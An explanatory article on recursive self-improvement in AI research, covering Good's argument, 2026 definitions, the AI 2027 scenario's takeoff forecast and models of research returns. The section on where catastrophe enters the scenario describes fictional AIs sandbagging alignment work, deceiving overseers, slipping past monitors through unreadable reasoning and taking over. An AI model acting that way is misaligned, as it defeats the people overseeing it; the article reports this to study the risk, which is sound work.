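# Recursive self-improvement in AI research: the idea, the AI 2027 scenario, and how to tell whether it has begun

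## What does recursive self-improvement mean?

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. People dispute how much of the work the AI must do before the term applies. The mathematician Alan Turing touched on the idea in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good built an argument on it in 1965, before any machine could attempt it. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, when the companies that make the most capable AI systems began to give those systems a growing share of the companies' programming and experiments. Much of the interest and alarm comes from the possibility that each improvement might speed up the next. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which now usually means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

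### How people build an AI system

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question or a file of code, into an output, such as an answer or a corrected file. A computer sets these numbers through training. It shows the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, describes the usual stages. The model first learns to predict text that humans wrote. It then goes through several more rounds of training, and in some of these it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. These later rounds have begun to use as much computing power as the first stage, or more. After training, the numbers stay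 fixed while people use the model.

Building a better model normally requires a new round of training. At the large companies, "self-improvement" therefore mostly means that one model helps to build the next, though in some experiments a program does rewrite its own code as it runs.

Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas. Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. In 2012 a model called AlexNet set a new standard at recognising images. According to estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match it has since fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes, with only the occasional breakthrough. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress. If a company doubles its training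 compute and its new methods need half as much for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year by multiplying the yearly gains from cheaper hardware (1.5 times), rising investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times). Because money and chips account for a good part of this growth, fast progress doesn't prove that AI is recursively improving itself.

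An AI agent is a model running in a loop. It examines the state of its task, chooses an action such as running a program or searching a file, checks the result, and repeats until the task is done. The same model answering one question is not an agent. The software around the model that makes the loop possible (its instructions, tools and memory) is called a harness, and an agent can often edit its own harness.

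To carry out AI research, such an agent would have to choose questions, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and train full-size models. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw the easy problems first. The researcher has to decide whether to test this idea or one of the hundreds of others that could use the same computers. Someone then writes code to sort the problems and feed them to a model in the new order. The experiment involves training two small models, one with each ordering, and perhaps repeating this to see whether the difference holds up. Somebody has to judge whether a two-point gain is real, whether it would survive in a model a thousand times larger, and whether the change made the model worse at anything else. If the idea passes, it goes with many others into the full training of the next model, which ties up a great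 many chips for a long time and which engineers must keep running when machines fail.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, building infrastructure and supervising training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. Anthropic reported that its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in their judgement about which goals to pursue.

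### Good's argument, and the premise that carries it

Turing (1950) raised the possibility in passing, in reply to the objection that a machine can never be the subject of its own thought. He wrote that a machine could help to write its own programs, and could change them after observing the results of its behaviour, so as to achieve some purpose more effectively. He expected this in the near future. Later in the paper he compared minds to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away if the pile is below a critical size, but grows until it destroys the pile if it is above that size. Turing suggested that most human minds are "subcritical", producing on average less than one idea in reply to each idea they receive, and he asked whether a machine could be supercritical. He was writing about ideas and had no theory of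 machines designing machines, but later versions of the debate return to his condition that each step must yield more than one further step.

The full argument came from I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes up only a few sentences, and in steps it goes like this:

1. Let an ultraintelligent machine be one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Suppose that someone builds one.
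2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point. He also guessed that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This was his answer to people who saw no use in a machine that only matched human intelligence, since people can already make human brains by having children.

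Good's definition claims nothing by itself, but his argument makes a substantive assumption that somebody will build the machine. The second step, that designing machines is intellectual work, is plainly true. The third step is fairly secure too. If people built the machine, and it is a better designer than people, it should be able to design something better than itself, unless its makers happened to reach the limit of what is possible on their first attempt. However, Good compares the machine with any single person, whereas large organisations build modern AI systems. Genewein and colleagues take this into account by requiring a superintelligence to outperform groups of thousands of experts working together for years.

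All this yields only one better machine. An explosion requires the process to repeat, with a first AI creating a second, which creates a third, each more capable than its maker. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left this repetition implicit. It depends on the premise that each new machine is better at designing machines, by enough to keep up with the difficulty of the next improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers named this premise the proportionality thesis in 2010. In his wording, increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes the thesis in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which collects definitions from 1965 onwards.

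The outcome depends on whether the improvements shrink from one generation to the next. If every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the latest machine after fifty generations is more than a hundred times better than the first. If the first improvement is 10% but each later one is half the size of the one before, the machines never get more than about 21% better than the first, however many generations follow. Good's third step holds in both cases, because each machine designs a better one, but only the first case leads to dramatic improvement.

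The AI researcher J. S. Hall made a related logical argument. If humans can, given enough time, create an AI that is their equal, that AI could then create another of the same level. It does not follow that either AI could improve without limit.

The name came long after the argument. Ord traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, in 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used the close variant "recursive self-enhancement" and listed it among the reasons why AI might pass the human level very quickly. In a 2007 chapter, he described "seed AI", a system designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's notion was distinctive because it required the improvement to expand the system's capacity to improve, not only its performance at some task. A system that gets better at chess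 by practising has improved, but the process is recursive only if the system also gets better at finding ways to improve.

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's 2008 post on recursive self-improvement, a process that is good at developing other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or go "FOOM" (his word for a sudden runaway rise), and is very unlikely to produce progress on a human scale. This prediction suits a lone program rewriting itself, but it suits less well the way the loop has begun to form, in a company where people and AI systems share the work and the split shifts year by year.

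### What the term covers in 2026

Anthropic uses the phrase to mean an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". The essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes five stages of progress towards this. In the first, people write all the code. In the second, they copy snippets from chatbots. In the third, coding agents write and edit whole files. In the fourth, where Anthropic placed itself in 2026, agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The fifth, "closing the loop", is dated "20XX?". By this definition, recursive self-improvement had not happened, and Anthropic added that it was not inevitable.

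Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define recursive self-improvement much more broadly, as any process in which AI helps with its own research and development, the improved AI helps more, and so on. They use "self" in no philosophical sense, only to mean that the process refers back to itself. They distinguish three routes by analogy with how humans became more capable. The "genetic" route is through better code and designs, including model architectures, training methods and chips. The "memetic" route is through data, meaning anything one AI produces that saves a later one effort, such as software tools, proofs and worked solutions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go this way, by learning from its own games while its design stayed the same. The "cooperative" route is division of labour among many agents, where specialisation frees resources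 that the group can reinvest. Their example is Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to farm. They are least sure of this route, because groups of agents today gain mostly from working in parallel and only a little from specialising.

Under this broad definition, recursive self-improvement has been under way for years. Genewein and colleagues count automated searches for better model designs, AI help with chip layout and AI assistance in writing research code as weak loops "arguably already at play". Ord uses the term just as broadly, to cover everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and from gains that explode to gains that quickly fizzle out.

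So two well-informed people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Clark has used the term both ways. In a June 2026 newsletter that Cunningham quotes, he distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI is smart enough to design its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies get a compounding speedup in productivity.

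The research literature also uses the term in another way. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted them along two axes, one of which is what the system improves. In 393 papers, the system improves its behaviour in use, as when a model criticises and revises its own draft or an agent rewrites its harness. In 340, it produces data or rewards for its own training. Another 318 concern the evaluator, which determines which version counts as better and can be a test suite, a proof checker or a second model acting as judge. Only 139 deal specifically with AI doing AI research, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

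The other axis is how far the loop is closed. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal steers the improvement while people audit the outcome and decide what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its improvements with no human review. Nearly everything in the survey falls in the middle category. Chen and colleagues call this kind of work bounded self-refinement because the system improves against a fixed external standard. They reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the standard or the improvement process itself. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited, because the most advanced work happens inside companies and outsiders see only what those companies publish.

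The survey also defines a closed loop less strictly than Anthropic does. An agent that rewrites its own instructions overnight and keeps whatever raises its test score meets the survey's definition. In Anthropic's sense, the loop is closed only when AI systems can design, build and test their successors without human researchers.

### Four rungs

Most of these uses fall into place on a ladder with four rungs.

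1. AI assists researchers. People do most of the work and use AI for pieces of it.
2. AI does most of the work under human direction. People choose the questions and judge the results, while AI writes the code and runs the experiments.
3. AI does all of it. The loop is closed.
4. Progress accelerates from one generation to the next. Because of what AI contributes, each new generation arrives sooner than the last, or brings a larger improvement.

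Genewein and colleagues, like Ord, use the term for the first rung and everything above it. Anthropic defines it as the third rung. Good's argument starts at about the third rung and ends at the fourth.

The first three rungs concern who does the work, while the fourth concerns what happens to the pace of research. An AI that doubles the speed of research once makes progress faster, but progress accelerates only if the next model raises the speed again.

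Full automation does not guarantee this. AI could do all of the research but do it badly. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a passage Cunningham quotes, uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can just barely keep a sector going without humans, "painstakingly limping along by themselves". A laboratory at that point has reached the third rung but would probably be slower than one that kept its people. Even in a capable automated laboratory, each improvement might be smaller than the one before, as in the halving example above. Genewein and colleagues list further reasons why the process could stall: experiments take time and compute however fast the researcher thinks, repeated self-training often reaches a plateau (as AlphaZero's did), and nobody knows how to produce reliable tests as quickly as a self-improving system would use them up. Working out how these forces balance requires mathematical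 models and measurement, not just definitions.

A better product also differs from a better improver, since a loop can produce steadily better systems while the procedure that improves them stays as its programmers wrote it. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds that in existing systems the improving procedure is almost always a fixed program, so that "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop". Zihan Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a "swap test" that would tell the two apart. It gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then compares the successors they produce on tasks that were not used in development. They read 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of these, 26 claimed a better improver, and only four had compared an earlier and a later one from identical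 starting points at a matched budget. Even a successful swap test shows only a single gain. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find the advantage growing. The evidence for the fourth rung is therefore thin, even in small systems that researchers can easily rerun.

The fourth rung might also begin before the third. In its essay, Anthropic argues that acceleration could compound even if AI never learns to choose good research questions. People would set the direction, which is a few per cent of the work, and AI would do the rest. Each person could then direct far more research than before, and more still with each better model. Anthropic adds that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and seldom from flashes of insight. This is Clark's prosaic version, which doesn't require AI that can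 work alone.

The speedup has a limit, though. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose people keep 5% of the work and do it no faster than before. If AI makes the remaining 95% ten times faster, the whole process goes about seven times faster. If AI makes that part a hundred times faster, the whole goes about seventeen times faster, and it can never go more than twenty times faster. Each better model would still increase the pace, but by less each time, until people either sped up their own part or handed it to AI. By mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers had already met a mild form of this problem, when Claude was producing code faster than they could review it.

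## How does AI 2027 get from coding agents to superintelligence?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. The scenario puts dates and quantities on the kind of loop Good had imagined. In it, the AI systems of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, take over more and more of its research and far surpass people at every cognitive task by December 2027. The arms race with China and the possible extinction of humanity both depend on how fast recursive self-improvement speeds up OpenBrain's research.

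The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee whose 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 held up well. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean work with them at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. The team started from the present and asked what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and began again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players simulate the arrival of advanced AI, and on comments from more than 100 people.

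Up to the end of 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI-driven research speeds up those trends, and the forecast is based on much less evidence. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page explains that the tabletop exercises start in April 2027 because nothing later in the story feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". OpenBrain has only just automated its programming by then, so most of the intelligence explosion is still to come.

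The team later clarified on the scenario's website, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, that the 2027 in the title was their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. Alexander had explained this at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that quickly. The team has revised its dates several times since.

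### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

OpenBrain focuses on AI that is good at AI research, because automating any part of that research helps the company pull ahead of its rivals. It finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. Agent-1 knows more facts than any person and quickly solves well-specified programming problems, but it does badly at long tasks, even simple ones. In early 2026, Agent-1 gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 1.5, meaning algorithmic progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI help.

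By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which it trains continuously. Each day's version learns from data that the previous day's version produced. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at engineering. It is weaker at choosing what to study and which experiments to run (called "research taste"), where it only matches OpenBrain's 25th-percentile scientist. Every researcher now manages a team of AIs, and the multiplier reaches 3. In February, China steals the model, and the theft keeps a Chinese company within a few months of OpenBrain for the rest of the story.

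With thousands of copies of Agent-2 at work, OpenBrain makes two advances in March. The first lets a model pass its internal numbers back to itself instead of writing its reasoning as text. This "neuralese" could carry over a thousand times more information than text, but people can't read it. In the second, OpenBrain uses a lot of extra compute to get better answers from a model, for instance by running many copies and keeping the best result. It then trains a new model to give answers of that quality with less compute, and repeats the process.

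The result is Agent-3, which programs better than any human but still relies on people for research taste. By June most of OpenBrain's employees can no longer contribute anything useful, and the best researchers wake up each morning to another week's worth of progress. Progress would still be only half as fast without these researchers. On the ladder from the previous section, progress is therefore accelerating, but the loop has not yet closed.

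In AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027. A single copy working at human speed is better at AI research than any person. Agent-5 follows in November, and one copy exceeds the best human researcher by twice as much as that researcher exceeds a typical OpenBrain scientist.

| System | Date in the story | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | No figure | No figure | 1.5 |
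| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Thousands | No figure | 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 |
| Agent-3 | June 2027 | 250,000 | No figure | 10 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 times | 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | 400,000 | No figure | 250 |

The multiplier for Agent-5 comes from a short summary by the AI Futures Project, which gives 250 for AI at that level.

### Where the catastrophe enters

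OpenBrain has a document that sets out the goals and rules it wants its models to follow, but training can only reward what graders can check. Graders can tell honest answers from dishonest ones on well-defined technical questions, but on everything else they end up rewarding answers that merely look honest. Agent-3 therefore learns to do what looks good to the company, though it isn't working against anyone. Much more training on long, difficult tasks gives Agent-4 drives to succeed at them, to keep doing AI research and to avoid losing influence, and it treats honesty as an annoying constraint.

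OpenBrain then assigns Agent-4 to design Agent-5. Any AI with the wrong goals can do damage through its own actions, but one that designs other AIs can also build those goals into its successor. Oversight weakens at the same time. People already need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, so OpenBrain relies on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, but Agent-3 can't understand Agent-4's neuralese. Agent-4 also runs the company's computer security.

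Some inconclusive evidence comes to light. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some tasks in alignment research (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), as if they had been holding back. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity detect signs that it is thinking about deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about this evidence. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with the Chinese company only two months behind.

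The story splits at this decision, and in both versions the vote is 6–4. In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running after some superficial fixes. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the trust of nearly everyone in government. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs strike a deal and hand over to a joint successor. In mid-2030, when robots can run the economy, that successor kills almost all of humanity with biological weapons.

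In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts the shared memory that links Agent-4's copies and brings in outside researchers, who question the copies separately and catch them contradicting one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. This slows research a lot, since Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70. Safer-1's successors become superintelligent and obey the committee, which leaves a very small group with enormous power. The authors think slowing down is the better choice, but they don't recommend this ending as a plan.

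The catastrophe in AI 2027 depends on whether humans can follow the AIs' reasoning, as well as on speed. AI 2027 acknowledges that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in English that mostly reflects their actual reasoning. Misaligned goals would then be much easier to notice, and AI 2027 says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### What the progress multiplier measures

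*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement, defines the multiplier exactly by comparing two versions of the leading AI company. One uses AI to speed up its algorithmic research. The other doesn't, although it may still run experiments on AI models and use them to generate training data. Neither may add much compute. If the company without AI help needs N weeks to make the algorithmic progress that the other makes in one week, the multiplier is N. The comparison covers the whole research process, including the time spent waiting for experiments, so a multiplier of 10 requires much more than writing code ten times faster.

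In June 2027 OpenBrain has a multiplier of 10, so it makes as much algorithmic progress in a month as humans alone would make in ten. Its overall pace rises by less, because new chips arrive no faster than before. AI 2027 assumes that algorithms and growing compute each account for about half of normal progress. If each normally contributes half a unit a month, a multiplier of 10 raises the contribution from algorithms to five units while compute still contributes half a unit, for a total of 5.5 instead of one. AI 2027 rounds this to a fivefold increase in the overall pace. The same calculation for March, when the multiplier is 4, gives 2.5, which AI 2027 describes as roughly a doubling.

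The multiplier is also relative to what people would have achieved from the same starting point, and their progress slows as the easy discoveries run out. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If ordinary research halves the cost every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. But if only five to ten halvings remain before research runs into hard limits, the gains would end after 18 to 37 days, having covered five to ten years of ordinary progress rather than a hundred.

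In the table, algorithmic progress in March 2027 is only four times as fast, even though the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each sped up 30 times. That equals the raw programming labour of 1.5 million such people. The speedup is this small because programming is only one part of research. Even when programming takes almost no time, experiments still have to run on a limited number of chips, and people still have to interpret the results and decide what to try next.

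OpenBrain gains mainly by using its chips better. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the largest gain, 1.5 to 3 times, from concentrating them on the most important team. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because any one team would leave many of them idle while it wrote code. If AI writes the code almost instantly, that team can keep all the chips busy. Running smaller experiments might speed research up by a further 1.2 to 2 times, as might catching bugs and stopping failed runs early. Designing more informative experiments might speed it up by another 1.1 to 1.5 times. But identical copies of the AI share blind spots, which might reduce the speed by up to a fifth. Multiplying these guesses gives about 5.8. The supplement's final estimate for AI of this kind is 5, and the scenario uses 4.

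### How the takeoff supplement gets its dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland's supplement estimates how long it would take to get from automated programming to superintelligence. It assumes that the company automates programming in March 2027 and does not increase its training compute after that. It therefore forecasts a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. The forecast has four milestones.

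| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human programmer's job in AI research, faster and in many copies | 4 years | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best human AI researcher's whole job, faster and in many copies | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
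| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | – | 2,000 | April 2028 |

For each gap, AI 2027 first estimates how long human researchers would need to cross it with a fixed staff, fixed chips and no AI help. It then divides this time by the progress multiplier, which rises during the gap as the AI improves.

Kokotajlo and Lifland see a 15% chance that there is no gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, because the first superhuman coder also turns out to have good research taste. They give a 25% chance that closing the gap only requires new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. They give a 30% chance that these exercises would also need much more compute, so people would first have to find more efficient methods, which might take five years. The remaining 30% covers an unsolved scientific problem,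 such as how to learn from far less data, for which they also allow about five years. If there is a gap, their overall estimate is four years, with an 80% range from 1.5 to 10.

If the multiplier stayed at 5, four years of human research would take nearly ten months. At 25, it would take about two months. The multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 during the work and averages about 12, so the research takes roughly four months. The AI 2027 simulation gives a median of 0.3 years, a little under four months, and a one-in-ten chance that the research takes more than 0.95 years.

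AI 2027 extrapolates to estimate the next gap, up to the superintelligent AI researcher. It assumes that matching the company's median researcher takes a total of ten years' worth of human research, and that matching the best researcher takes another five, which raises the total by half, to 15 years. By definition, the superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, measured in ratios. The total must therefore grow by half twice more, to 22.5 years and then to about 34, which means about 19 more years of human research. The result is very sensitive to the five-year assumption. If that step took ten years, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19.

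The human-only times in the table grow about fivefold from one gap to the next, but the multiplier grows even faster over most of the sequence. The median calendar time is 0.3 years for each of the first two gaps and 0.16 years for the last. Each AI is therefore better at research by enough to keep up with the difficulty of the next improvement, a condition that Good left implicit. In the supplement, this condition holds because of the multipliers chosen.

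They based these multipliers on small surveys and their own judgement. To get 25 for the superhuman AI researcher, they began with researchers who think 30 times faster but have only a thirtieth of the chips for each hour of thought. Informal polls suggested that this shortage would cut the gain from 30 times to about 7. They then adjusted for having 30 times as many workers, for every worker being as good as the best, and for the lack of variety among copies. This gave 26. A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave 24. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for having only top researchers, which came from a survey of eight people they knew at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Extending the itemised method they had used for the superhuman coder gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

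The increase from 25 to 250 depends on answers from the same eight people. Their median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best research taste would progress 3.25 times faster than one whose researchers all had average taste. The superintelligent researcher is two such jumps above the best human, which multiplies the speed by 3.25 twice, or about 10 times in total.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, even though they treat the multipliers as known. Forecasters from another group, FutureSearch, expected a slower but still very fast takeoff, with medians of 0.55 years for the gap worked through above and one year for the gap after it.

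### Objections to the takeoff forecast

Several critics invoked Amdahl's law, including the software engineer Steve Newman in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under this law, if AI gives no help with 1% of the work, research can never go more than a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo replied that the forecast already took such bottlenecks into account. Part of the disagreement was over definitions. The supplement defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does every mental part of the job 30 times faster than the best human, so no thinking remains at human speed. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted that he had misunderstood the term. He still found the very high speedups hard to believe, but said his intuition might be wrong.

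The definition doesn't make experiments run any faster, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that AI could choose better experiments. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all. Progress could still more than double if each experiment taught the researchers several times as much. This is a sound reply to the simple form of Amdahl's law, but it depends on research taste improving far beyond the best human level. They believe that better taste could eventually make research at least a thousand times more productive. They point out that taste varies widely among researchers and shows no sign of levelling off at the top. That is a reason to expect some room for improvement, but it hardly shows how much. They call their reasoning about the ceiling "highly speculative", and add that the scenario would go much the same way if the multiplier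 levelled off at 1,000.

Newman raised further doubts in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. He broke a multiplier of 2,500 down into choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and running each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Any one of these would be remarkable. He was also sceptical about the beginning of the process. Engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code, so a fivefold speedup would require AI to automate well over 80% of AI research or to improve on people's research taste. The company would have to build that AI without much help from AI. Lifland replied that large programming projects already demand judgement, such as noticing when an approach is failing, and that AI which learns this from programming could apply it to other work.

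Newman's other main worry was that the scenario leaves no time to learn from the outside world. Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, had tested its cars on real roads for years before it rented a car park in San Francisco and discovered that its idle cars would honk at one another all night. OpenBrain's AIs have to become superhuman at business and biology within months, almost entirely through simulated practice. In the supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge a similar problem with research itself. They say that the difficulty of finding reliable right answers for training research taste could be a "huge conceptual blocker". But they reply that programmers also do work that is hard to grade, so the method that produced the superhuman coder might also work for research taste with some adjustment.

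Kokotajlo conceded more on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when they have experience of similar ones. He called the criticism reasonable and said the team probably had a bias to correct, insofar as its method resembled planning. He wanted to think more about how close the resemblance was.

Researchers disagree more deeply about how quickly improvements become harder to find. They measure this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement comes sooner than the last. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then of the research group Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and experiments, so a software intelligence explosion would end before making software ten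 times more efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers imply an r of about 4. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model they adapted, had estimated 2 in 2022 and had since lowered this to 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought Davidson gave too little weight to new abilities. He mainly measured how much less compute newer methods needed to match an older AI, but some newer methods produce abilities that older ones could never reach with any amount of compute. They noted that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs.

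## Would the loop speed up or fade?

Once AI does the research, better AI adds research labour, but the remaining improvements become harder to find. The loop speeds up or fades depending on which effect is stronger.

A company can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow, so the extra labour could be enormous. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many researchers OpenAI's chips could match. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that fills a person's working day. The chips could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an expert-level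 AI needed no more compute than today's models. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Halving the compute a model needs would also double the number of copies.

Research can get harder without progress fading, as the chip industry shows. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020) that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, which is just over four doublings of the workforce. At Moore's pace, transistor counts doubled some twenty times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of the researchers.

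### The rule for r

For AI software, r measures the same kind of exchange, in doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort. Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it grows, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed; if it is lower, the gain is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. After full automation, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Since r equals λ/β, this rate rises as the software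 improves if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Suppose that r is 1.5, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. To double efficiency again, the researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, so each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the one before. But the first doubling also doubled the number of researchers, so the second takes only 79% as long, or about 9.5 months. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work as the one before, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 35% longer.

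| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 | 7.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 | 22 | 29 |

Software keeps improving in the bottom row, only ever more slowly.

The calculation makes the simplifying assumptions that AI already does all of the research, that nothing else (such as chips for experiments) runs short, that each improvement is put to use immediately, and that r never changes. It also treats making AI better as equivalent to adding more AI researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion", a growing number of equally able researchers, and may understate what is possible, since AI could also work on becoming cleverer.

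### How well do researchers know r?

Most of the evidence comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for Epoch AI. They compared how fast software had improved in three subfields with how fast research effort had grown, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Their central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision (90% range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). The estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, was also above 1 (0.38 to 2.71). The ranges are wide, and only the one for language models lies wholly above 1.

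Ho and Whitfill openly acknowledge the weaknesses in these data. Counting only papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision and are used in language models. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise r. For output, they had only an average rate of improvement for each subfield and had to assume it was constant.

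Computer chess has the best records, because programs' playing strength has been rated year after year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which compares published estimates, lists an earlier study by Erdil and co-authors that put r for chess at 0.83. That is below 1, though chess programs may be a poor guide to language models.

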